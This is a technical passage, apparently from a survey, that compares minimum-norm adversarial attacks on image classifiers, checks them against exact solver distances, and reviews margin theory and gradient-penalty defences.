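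If the number of steps is fixed in advance and set too low, an attack can fail on more images or overestimate the distance. One test used an MNIST network trained with interval bounds, a method intended to make robustness provable. FMN changed the label of 89% of images with 1,000 steps but only 68% with 100, and ALMA's median distance grew fourfold with the same reduction. SuperDeepFool changed every label, using 52 gradients on average, and its median distance was 1.37. ALMA's was slightly smaller, at 1.26, with 1,000 gradients. DeepFool's median was 5.31, and the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on fewer than 5% of images with 90,000 gradients.

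Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also replaced one of AutoAttack's PGD variants with SuperDeepFool. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, at an l2 budget of 0.5, the modified ensemble used 23% to 65% fewer gradients. Compared with the original ensemble, it gave lower robust accuracy on four networks, by up to 4.2 percentage points, the same on one and higher on one. The original had therefore missed a noticeable number of adversarial examples on some networks.

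### AttackBench

Comparisons by the inventors of an attack usually favour that attack. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this bias by giving every attack the same networks, images and computing budget. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. For each image, they allowed each attack a combined total of 2,000 forward passes (which compute scores) and backward passes (which compute gradients), enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. They did not test SuperDeepFool.

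They had no true distances either. As a substitute they recorded, for each image, the smallest distance that any of the attacks found. They then compared each attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget with the curve these combined results produce:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on unperturbed images, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the combined results reduce robust accuracy to zero. A is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A\* is the area under the combined curve. An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%.

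The score is not a ratio of distances. Suppose two correctly classified images have best distances of 1 and 3. Then ρ is 1, ε₀ is 3 and A\* is the mean distance, 2. An attack that finds distances of 2 and 3 has A = 2.5 and scores 50%, although its mean distance is only 25% too large. An attack that finds distances of 1 and 6 scores 100%, because any distance above ε₀ counts as ε₀.

To include fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues doubled or halved each attack's budget until they had a budget at which it succeeded and one at which it failed, then narrowed the gap by binary search. These attacks did very well. In l2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and APGD (a self-tuning version of PGD from AutoAttack) tied for first with an average of 92.9%, and FMN was close behind at 90.8%. DDN also came first on ImageNet. In l-infinity, the two versions of APGD led on CIFAR-10 with about 97.5%.

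DeepFool was among the five worst l2 attacks on CIFAR-10. Its best implementation scored 40.6% on average, but its scores differed greatly between networks. The table gives the l2 scores, in per cent, for one implementation of each attack.

| Attack | Undefended WRN-28-10 | Adversarial training with extra data | Certified defence | Confidence-calibrated training | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
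| DeepFool | 67.2 | 50.0 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 | 94.4 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 |
| DDN | 98.0 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 96.4 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 |
| FAB | 96.9 | 95.6 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 98.4 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 |

On the undefended network, nearly all the modern attacks come close to the best combined result, and only DeepFool is far behind. The ranking changes on the defended networks, where ALMA is the best of these attacks on two and mediocre on two others. FAB is excellent on four networks and nearly useless on the fifth, a k-winners-take-all network. DeepFool fails there too, because both attacks use the same linearisation to estimate where the boundary is, and the network's misleading gradients make that estimate wrong.

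DDN came first in AttackBench, although it had found clearly larger perturbations than FMN, FAB and ALMA in the ImageNet tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues. The Carlini–Wagner attack can also do well with far fewer than 90,000 gradients. Most libraries run it for 10,000 steps by default and repeat this for each value of c, but when Cinà and colleagues shortened it to fit the 2,000 passes, it still scored about 96% on the undefended network. DeepFool used only about 160 passes there, and a higher limit would not have helped it, because it stops once the label changes.

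The implementation affected scores almost as much as the choice of attack. On the undefended network, FMN scored 97.5% in one library and 66.2% in another. APGD's l1 score on CIFAR-10 dropped from 90.9% in the original code to about 26% in a third library, which used up the budget early because it restarted the attack from five random points instead of one. On ImageNet, the original APGD code did badly, scoring 36.2% in l2 against 95.9% for a version that used a different loss. Some implementations crashed, including one of DeepFool that failed on a whole batch if any image in it had a label number equal to the number of classes. A published distance therefore depends on the library and its default settings as well as the attack.

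Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size does not determine the length of the step, and reduce the step size as the search goes on. DeepFool does not do either of these things.

No attack scored 100% on average, so there is reason to run several and keep the smallest distance for each image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench's scores to choose attacks, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) studies ensembles of minimum-norm attacks. It also includes runs aimed at a particular wrong class, though any wrong label still counts as a success. Choosing a target changes the direction of the search, which can help when the nearest boundary belongs to a class that an untargeted attack would miss. Beyond images, *MiniFool* (2025) presents an attack for physics data that numerically minimises the change together with a term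 for the desired score, and scales the change by the uncertainty of the measurements. It is slower than many alternatives.

### Comparison with exact distances

All of these comparisons measure attacks against other attacks. If every attack misses the same nearby boundary, the combined result will miss it too, and only an exact solver can determine whether this has happened.

An exact solver must account for the on-off patterns of the ReLUs without trying every one. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, extends the simplex method for linear problems. It initially allows violations of the ReLU equations, then repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into on and off cases only when repairs keep failing. Each query gives a yes-or-no answer for one region, so finding a distance takes a series of queries.

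Tjeng and colleagues instead wrote the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit has input z, which always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, and output y. One switch a, equal to 0 or 1, and four linear conditions describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

The conditions force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If the bounds show that z cannot change sign, the unit needs no switch. The solver then searches for the smallest δ that gives some wrong class at least as high a score as the right one. It keeps track of the size of the smallest successful perturbation found so far and a proven lower bound on the distance. When the two are equal, that value is the exact distance.

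Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, used this solver for the largest comparison described here between the distances attacks find and the exact ones, covering about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The one similar earlier study they mention checked the Carlini–Wagner attack on 90 MNIST images. They measured all distances in l-infinity and released the results as a dataset called UG100. For each dataset, they trained three small architectures with ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and a version of adversarial training that makes the network easier for the solver to handle.

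They ran seven attacks on every image and kept the closest adversarial example. The attacks were DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack, FGSM, PGD, BIM (an iterated FGSM), the Brendel–Bethge attack (which starts from a misclassified point and follows the boundary inwards) and random noise. The distance to the closest example was on average 4.09% above the exact distance on MNIST and 2.21% above it on CIFAR-10. A linear fit between the two distances explained more than 99% of the variation on both datasets. An error this regular is easy to correct if exact distances are available for estimating the correction.

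Individual attacks did worse than the pool, and their order depended on the dataset:

| Attack | Average excess, MNIST | Average excess, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 18.5% | 509% |

DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10, and removing it raised the pool's error there from 2.2% to 4.0%, more than removing any other attack did. On MNIST, removing the Brendel–Bethge attack had the largest effect, raising the error from 4.1% to 6.8%. Running several of the attacks for far fewer iterations made little difference, with the pool's average error at 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

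In all six pairs, the distance was overestimated more for the adversarially trained network than for the ordinary one. On one MNIST architecture, adversarial training increased the overestimate from 4.5% to 8.8%. Attacks that overestimate the distance more on a defended network will exaggerate the benefit of the defence, although in this study only by a few per cent.

Marro and Lombardi had to leave out the images for which the solver failed to reach an exact answer. These made up an average of 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10, and 44% for one CIFAR-10 network. If the attacks are also less accurate on images that are hard for the solver, the true average errors are higher than reported.

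The main limitation is that the networks were small, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters. The largest one for CIFAR-10 had 18,234, while WRN-28-10 has about 2,000 times as many. The CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary training classified only 48% to 56% of test images correctly. Even at this size, the project took about 45,000 hours of processor time.

There is little reason to expect errors of 2% to 4% to carry over to networks of that size. DeepFool's error seems to grow much larger. Its estimate was only 6% too high on the small CIFAR-10 networks, but on WRN-28-10 its median was almost three times SuperDeepFool's. The norms and the versions of DeepFool also differ, so network size may not be the whole explanation. The stronger attacks agree much better with one another on large undefended networks, where several find medians between 0.09 and 0.12. This makes a large shared error less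 likely but doesn't rule one out, because these attacks all follow gradients and could miss the same part of the boundary. For a large network, the smallest distance found by a varied set of attacks is the best available estimate of the input margin, but nobody has measured how far it lies above the true value.

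## Does ordinary training already enlarge the distance?

Attacks on undefended networks showed that ordinary training leaves the boundary very close to the data. Well-known theorems also show that gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to lower the loss, enlarges a margin even when the loss has no margin term. These results are consistent because, for a deep network, the margin in the theorems is not the input margin, which is the distance from an input to the boundary.

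### Linear classifiers

Soudry and colleagues proved the first such theorem in 2018 for linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels without error. They showed that gradient descent on the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−q) for an example with logit margin q, makes the weight vector w grow without limit while its direction converges to that of the support vector machine (summarised in Lyu and Li, 2019, *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*). The support vector machine's boundary is as far as possible, in l2 distance, from the nearest training example.

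The loss never reaches zero, so a longer w always lowers it further. Once w is long, the examples nearest the boundary account for almost all of the loss. If two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 and w has length 10, their logit margins are 10 and 20, and the nearer one contributes about 22,000 times as much loss. Gradient descent then turns w almost entirely in response to the nearer example, which moves the boundary away from that example. This happens slowly, because the length of w grows only as the logarithm of the training time.

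In this classifier, w is both the parameter vector and the gradient of the logit with respect to the input. Dividing the logit margin by ‖w‖ therefore gives the input margin, so the theorem is about distance to the decision boundary.

### The normalised margin of a deep network

Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by cᴸ for some fixed L. A ReLU network without bias terms (the constants added within each layer) is homogeneous, with L equal to its number of layers. If we double all the weights of a three-layer network, its scores grow eightfold and its boundary stays where it was. To remove this arbitrary scale, they define

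normalised margin = smallest logit margin in the training set / ‖θ‖ᴸ

where θ is the list of all parameters and ‖θ‖ is its l2 norm.

The theorem applies once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases, and the gap between it and the exact normalised margin shrinks to zero. The proof splits the movement of θ into a change of length and a change of direction, and shows that every change of direction raises the smoothed margin. For ReLU networks, the theorem covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

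The direction of θ approaches a solution of the KKT (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions for the problem of minimising ‖θ‖ while keeping every logit margin at least 1. The support vector machine solves the same problem with w in place of θ. The KKT conditions extend the rule that the derivative is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints. Like that rule, they can also hold at points that are not minima. For a linear classifier, only the minimum satisfies them. For deep networks, Lyu and Li note that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent does not reach the largest normalised margin.

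### Why a larger normalised margin can mean a smaller distance

Even the largest normalised margin would not guarantee a large distance. The linearised distance is the logit margin divided by the norm of the input gradient, whereas the normalised margin is the logit margin divided by a power of the parameter norm. In a deep network, the input gradient also depends on how the layers combine and which ReLUs are active.

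*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives an example in which the two measures conflict. The input has 10,000 coordinates, and each of the 10,000 training examples has the value 100 in a different coordinate and zero elsewhere. Half of the examples are positive and half are negative. Two networks each have one ReLU unit per example, and they add the outputs of the positive examples' units and subtract those of the negative examples' units.

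In network A, a unit receives 2x/100 − 1, where x is its example's coordinate. This equals 1 on its own example and −1 on all the others. In network B, a unit receives x/100, which equals 1 on its own example and 0 on the others.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit margin on every example | 1 | 1 |
| ‖θ‖² | 20,004 | 10,001 |
| Normalised margin | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |
| Linearised distance (l2) | 50 | 100 |
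| True distance (l2) | 50 | 1.41 |

B has twice the normalised margin of A, but its boundary is 35 times closer. In A, a small change to an example affects only one unit, because the others are far from switching on. In B, the 5,000 units of the opposite class are all at the point of switching on, so raising each of their coordinates by 0.02 brings the score to zero. The linearised distance also ranks the networks in the wrong order, because software usually takes the slope of a ReLU at zero to be zero, which leaves those 5,000 units out of the gradient.

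### Proofs that training reaches the fragile network

The example shows only that the two measures can conflict. Vardi and colleagues also prove that, on certain datasets, gradient flow always ends at a fragile network. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks of any width, with any starting weights, provided that training reaches a low enough logistic or exponential loss. It makes three assumptions about the data:

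- Every example has length √d, where d is the number of input coordinates.
- Each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples.
- The examples are nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. If p is the largest absolute dot product between two of them, there are at most (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)) examples.

Under these assumptions, every network that satisfies the KKT conditions has a single perturbation that flips the label of every training example when it is subtracted from the positive examples and added to the negative ones. Its size is at most a constant times √(d/m), where m is the number of examples. If p stays bounded and m grows in proportion to d, this size stays bounded as d grows. Yet Vardi and colleagues also construct a network that classifies the same data correctly and keeps every example at a distance proportional to √d from the decision boundary.

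The KKT conditions make each unit's weights a weighted sum of training examples, with opposite signs for the two classes. Moving along the sum of all positive examples minus the sum of all negative ones therefore has a harmful or neutral effect on every unit. Each unit's input changes only slightly, but the effects add up across units, much as they do across pixels in the linear explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues. Because the direction depends only on the training data, the same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow could reach. This perturbation resembles the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues built with DeepFool.

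For random points with d coordinates, the limit on the number of examples is only about √d. In experiments with 100 to 1,000 coordinates, Vardi and colleagues went well beyond it, training on up to d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation much shorter than √d still flipped every example whose logit margin was within 10% of the smallest, and these made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the network width from 100 to 8,000 units had almost no effect. However, the points and labels were random, so the networks had no pattern to learn.

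*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes two of these limitations. The data form k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d, the training set can be arbitrarily large, and the result concerns new examples. The paper proves that gradient flow converges to a two-layer network that classifies new data accurately, but a perturbation much smaller than √d can change its predictions. Again, a network with distances proportional to √d exists, so a trained network can be accurate on new data even when its boundary is closer than necessary.

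These assumptions are still far from real images. The condition on the clusters is

k · (p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10

where p is now the largest absolute dot product between two centres and σ is the spread of a cluster in each coordinate. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. With exactly orthogonal centres and very tight clusters (σ = 1/√d), the condition then allows nine clusters. With σ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million coordinates. The theorems establish that margin maximisation can produce fragile networks, but they do not establish that it is why image classifiers are fragile, although Vardi and colleagues believe that it is.

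### Evidence that longer training helps

Lyu and Li found some benefit from a growing normalised margin. A larger normalised margin raises the Lipschitz lower bound on the input margins of the training examples, unless the Lipschitz constant of the network, rescaled to ‖θ‖ = 1, grows as fast. To test whether the distance grows in practice, they trained a convolutional network on MNIST far beyond the usual point and measured its l2 robustness at five stages with the Carlini–Wagner attack.

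Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the normalised margin grew about 21-fold and test accuracy fell from 99.3% to 99.1%. On test images, robust accuracy barely changed at l2 budgets below about 0.2 but improved noticeably at larger ones. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 935 epochs. The normalised margin then grew by another factor of 2.6 with little or no gain in robustness. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant may have changed as well, which would weaken the lower bound.

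The training was unusual because they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, which brought the loss down to about 10⁻⁸⁸². With a constant learning rate, the normalised margin after 10,000 epochs was less than a sixth as large. They also used only one attack, although changing its settings did not change the pattern.

In special cases, the theory does give a distance. Frei and colleagues cite three studies of two-layer networks with leaky ReLUs, units that shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. On linearly separable data, and under further assumptions, gradient flow turns such a network into a linear classifier.

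### Other architectures and optimisers

Many modern networks are not homogeneous. A residual connection, for example, adds a layer's input to its output. If the network's output is v·(x + Wx), where v and W are weights, multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies v·x by ten and v·Wx by a hundred. As the weights grow during training, v·Wx dominates and the network behaves increasingly like a homogeneous one.

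*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the margin theorem to non-homogeneous networks, including those with residual connections and a wider range of activation functions. The theorem requires the departure from homogeneity to grow more slowly than the main term, and the training loss to fall at some point below a threshold that depends on that departure. The normalised margin then rises almost steadily, and the direction of the parameters converges to a KKT point for the homogeneous network that remains in the limit. The margin is still normalised by a power of the parameter norm, so this theorem does not guarantee a large input margin either.

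The norm in the denominator depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Gronich and Vardi (2026) prove this in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* for several optimisers that use momentum, a running average of past gradients. Signum changes every weight by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the momentum. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, behaves similarly late in training. Muon, introduced in 2024, rescales each matrix of updates so that it stretches all the directions it acts on equally. For Muon, the norm in the denominator is the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

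For a linear classifier, the dual of each parameter norm is the norm of the distance that the optimiser enlarges:

| Optimiser | Norm of the parameters | Distance enlarged in a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without momentum | l2 | l2 |
| Signum, Adam | l-infinity | l1 |
| Muon | largest spectral norm | l2 |
| Coordinate descent (one weight at a time) | l1 | l-infinity |

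Adam therefore favours the l1 distance, even though robustness tests most often use l-infinity. The last row comes from earlier work by Gunasekar and colleagues on linear models.

In a deep network this translation fails, for the same reason as before. The proofs by Gronich and Vardi also assume a smooth network, a decaying learning rate and parameters whose direction converges, and they omit a small constant that Adam normally uses to avoid division by zero. When Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, each optimiser achieved the largest margin in its own norm, with ordinary ReLUs as well as smooth units. They leave open how this affects adversarial robustness.

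### Muon in adversarial training

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, compared how Muon, SGD (gradient descent on small random batches) and AdamW (a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step) affect robust accuracy when training includes attacks. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after adversarial training at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, using the best checkpoint as chosen on a small validation set. The last two networks are vision transformers and the others are convolutional.

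| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 |

Muon beat AdamW on all five networks but beat SGD only on the two large convolutional ones. Its advantage could also fade if training went on too long. On ViT-B, its robust accuracy fell from 30.4% to 19.9% by the last epoch. In an ImageNet trial with training against both l-infinity and l1 attacks, robust accuracy against l-infinity attacks was 22.2% for SGD, 19.0% for Muon and 7.6% for AdamW. Yan and colleagues caution that Muon may need more tuning at that scale.

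Yan and colleagues attribute Muon's stability to a limit on the weights. Each update has a spectral norm of about 1, and weight decay shrinks each weight matrix by a fraction λ per unit of learning rate, so the matrix's spectral norm cannot exceed roughly 1/λ unless it starts higher. They use λ = 0.0005, which gives a limit of 2,000 for each layer, far too loose to guarantee a useful distance. They describe the limit as a structural property, not a tight certificate.

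The study measured robust accuracy at fixed budgets, not distances or normalised margins, so it does not test the margin theorems directly. At the end of adversarial training against l1 attacks, AdamW had the lowest l1 robust accuracy of the three optimisers on all five networks. If the pattern for linear classifiers carried over, it should have done relatively well against these attacks. The theorem for Adam does not cover AdamW, whose weight decay keeps the weights from growing without limit.

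## What does penalising the input gradient do to the distance?

Ordinary training raises the logit margin, the numerator of the linearised distance, but does not directly limit the input gradient in the denominator. A gradient penalty limits it by adding to the training loss a term that grows with the size of an input gradient. If the logit margin stays the same while its gradient shrinks, the linearised distance grows.

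Most of these penalties, however, use the gradient of the loss rather than that of the logit margin. Training can shrink the loss gradient without moving the decision boundary.

### Adversarial training to first order

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss within a budget ε of each training image. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at image x. For a small change δ, the loss at x + δ is roughly ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·δ. By Hölder's inequality, the second term is at most ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ when δ has size at most ε, and some δ attains this value. Hence

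worst loss within ε ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗

Minimising the right-hand side means ordinary training with an added gradient penalty of weight ε. For an l-infinity budget, the penalty is the l1 norm of the loss gradient, and the worst δ is the FGSM step. Training on FGSM examples evaluates the loss at the end of that step, while the penalty uses only the loss's slope at the original image.

Many papers penalise the squared norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, derive this version by replacing the fixed limit on the size of the perturbation δ with a penalty. The attacker may choose a δ of any size and maximises the loss minus ‖δ‖²/(2ε). If the loss is linear, the best attack has size ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗ and raises this objective by (ε/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖∗².

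### A smaller penalty without a larger distance

Take a classifier with two classes and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^−m), where m is the logit margin, and let g be the dual norm of the gradient of m. By the chain rule,

dual norm of the loss gradient = sigmoid(−m) · g

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The sigmoid factor is close to 1 for a badly misclassified input and close to 0 for a confidently correct one. The linearised distance, m/g, has no such factor.

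With m = 2 and g = 4, the distance is 0.5 and the norm of the loss gradient is 0.119 × 4 ≈ 0.48. Halving g alone reduces the norm to 0.24 and doubles the distance to 1, which is the intended effect. Tripling all the original scores instead gives m = 6 and g = 12, which reduces the norm to 0.03 but leaves the distance at 0.5.

The table shows this example for a linear classifier, where the distance can be computed exactly. The attack budget is 0.6, which is always enough to cross the boundary.

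| Scores | m | g | Distance | Loss | Norm of loss gradient | First-order estimate of worst loss | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by ten | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.598 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Original | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.127 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Tripled | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.46 |

Tripling the scores lowers the estimated worst loss from 0.41 to 0.02, while the true worst loss rises from 0.91 to 1.46. The scores are exactly linear here, so the error comes entirely from the loss, which is almost flat at m = 6 and steep beyond the boundary. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by training directly on the ratio m/g.

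Misclassified training images counteract growth in the scores, because larger scores raise both their loss and their loss gradient. This effect is weak when the network classifies nearly every training image correctly.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, can make an attack fail by making the logits large. It trains a network with its logits divided by a constant, then removes the division. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, used a constant of 50. On two of their three datasets, the loss gradient became so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and FGSM returned the images unchanged. The apparent robustness disappeared when they used perturbations generated from another network.

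### Computing the penalty

Training with this penalty requires its derivative with respect to the weights, and the penalty is itself computed from a derivative with respect to the pixels. Double backpropagation uses two passes. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and the second differentiates through that entire computation with respect to the weights. Drucker and LeCun introduced the method in 1991 to improve performance on new data, long before adversarial examples became a concern.

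Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared l2 norm of the loss gradient with respect to the input to make networks more robust. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, on photographs of house numbers and on letters in varied typefaces. The penalised networks kept more of their accuracy than the others on FGSM examples built to fool other networks, but did much worse on examples built to fool them.

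There was some evidence that the boundary had moved. When Ross and Doshi-Velez attacked the penalised networks with methods that keep going until the label changes, the altered digits often looked like the target digit. In a pilot study, 11 participants found the resulting mistakes more reasonable than those of other networks. Such changes are larger than the imperceptible ones that fool an ordinary network, but Ross and Doshi-Velez did not test the networks with a strong minimum-norm attack.

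Double backpropagation is expensive for large networks. Finlay and Oberman replaced it with a finite difference, which estimates a slope from two values of the loss. Let d be the loss gradient divided by its l2 norm. Then

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ [(ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h]²

for a small step h, which they set to 0.01. One backward pass finds d, which the method then treats as a constant, and an ordinary second pass differentiates the right-hand side with respect to the weights. For l-infinity robustness, d is the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, divided by the square root of the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10 networks this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. On ImageNet, training took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

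Finlay and Oberman tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with four attacks and kept the closest adversarial example for each image. At an l-infinity budget of 2/255, the network with the stronger penalty had a robust accuracy of 81.5%, compared with 83.2% for PGD training at the same budget. At 8/255, the figures were 41.3% and 54.0%, while an undefended network scored about 1%. The penalty clearly helped, but the penalised network fell further behind PGD training as the budget grew, as expected for a method based on the slope at a single point. It classified 91.0% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.7% for the network with PGD training at 8/255, and trained in less than half the time.

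### Penalising the gradients of the scores

A penalty on the input gradient of the logits themselves has no sigmoid factor, so tripling the logits triples the penalty. Such a penalty can use the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel, and its Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a linear classifier, the Jacobian is the weight matrix, so penalising its norm shrinks the weights, much as a support vector machine does.

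Jakubovitz and Giryes, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, justify this penalty with DeepFool's distance estimate. For each rival class, the denominator of that estimate is the l2 norm of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian J, which is at most √2 times the Frobenius norm of the whole matrix. Therefore

linearised distance ≥ smallest logit gap / (√2 ‖J‖_F)

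The classification loss raises the numerator and the penalty lowers the denominator. But the right-hand side is a lower bound on an estimate of the distance, and that estimate can exceed the true distance. Shrinking all the scores also lowers the penalty without moving the boundary, and only the classification loss opposes this.

Jakubovitz and Giryes added the penalty in a second phase of training, once the network was accurate, because using it from the start reduced test accuracy. They then used DeepFool to measure the average distance as a fraction of the image's norm.

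| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.207 | 0.0121 |
| Adversarial training | 0.224 | 0.0123 |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.234 | 0.0143 |
| Penalty on differences between class gradients | 0.290 | 0.0208 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.342 | 0.0342 |
| Jacobian penalty with adversarial training | 0.363 | 0.0603 |

The Jacobian penalty nearly tripled the measured distance on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy rose from 88.8% to 89.2%. The penalty also did better than the one Hein and Andriushchenko proposed in 2017, which applies to differences between class gradients. That is surprising because DeepFool's formula divides by the norms of those differences. A gradient shared by all the logits increases the Jacobian's norm but does not affect which class the network predicts.

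The size of the gain is uncertain. The argument for the penalty and the measurement of the gain both rely on DeepFool, which can give a badly wrong comparison between two networks. The paper's other attacks were FGSM and JSMA, neither of which is a strong test.

Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per class, as in the earlier work of Sokolić and colleagues. ImageNet would need 1,000. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced these passes with random projections. They draw a random vector v of length 1 with one entry per class, compute the weighted sum of logits v·z, and differentiate that single number with respect to the input. With C classes,

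‖J‖_F² = C × the average of ‖∇(v·z)‖² over all directions v

Suppose there are two classes and the rows of J are (3, 4) and (0, 0), so the squared norm is 25. Projecting J onto a random unit vector v = (cos θ, sin θ) gives a squared norm of 25 cos² θ, which averages 12.5, and multiplying by C = 2 recovers 25. A single draw can be far off, but the errors largely cancel over a batch of images. On MNIST with batches of 100, one projection per image gave nearly the same network as the exact computation, and training took about 1.3 times the usual computation. The average Jacobian norm on test images fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy stayed at about 99%.

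### When the gradient changes near the image

A small gradient at x is no help if the gradient grows quickly along the way to the boundary. Finlay and Oberman account for this with a correction to the linearised distance. Let ω(ε) be the largest amount by which the logit margin can fall below its linear approximation within a distance ε. Then no change of size less than ε alters the label if

(m − ω(ε)) / g ≥ ε

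Setting ω = 0 gives the linearised distance. For the toy classifier with logit margin √x − 1, the margin at x = 4 is 1 and its slope is 0.25, so the linearised distance is 4, but the true distance is 3. At the boundary, the margin is 0.25 below its tangent line. Subtracting this gap from the initial margin before dividing by the slope gives the correct distance, (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3.

There is no efficient way to compute ω for a deep network, so Finlay and Oberman estimated it by sampling. The resulting limit failed on some images, so it is not a certificate. It still shows that robustness requires a large logit margin and a small linearisation error as well as a small gradient. Their finite differences give some indirect control over the linearisation error, because the loss at a distance h from the image depends on curvature as well as slope.

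Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, penalise curvature directly. They approximate the loss near x by a quadratic function and ask how far one must go to raise it by c, the amount needed for a misclassification. If s is the l2 norm of the loss gradient and ν is the largest curvature in any direction, the distance is at least

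(s/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/s²) − 1)

As the curvature ν approaches zero, this expression becomes c/s, the linearised distance computed from the loss. With c = s = 1, it equals 1 at ν = 0, 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.25 at ν = 24, even though the gradient at x is the same in all three cases.

This formula also explains much of the error in the logistic example. The loss there must rise by 0.57 to reach the boundary, and its gradient has norm 0.48, so c/s is 1.19, more than twice the true distance of 0.5. Including the curvature of the loss gives 0.58. Tripling the scores raises c/s to 23, while the formula with curvature gives 1.9. Including the curvature removes most of the error, but a quadratic function cannot closely match a loss that is flat near the image and steep beyond the boundary.

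The idea of penalising curvature came from studying adversarially trained networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on DeepFool's examples and found that the curvature of its loss dropped sharply. Simple attacks then became almost as effective as elaborate ones, because when the loss is nearly linear, one gradient step raises it nearly as much as twenty. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy against FGSM but only 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD, while the fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

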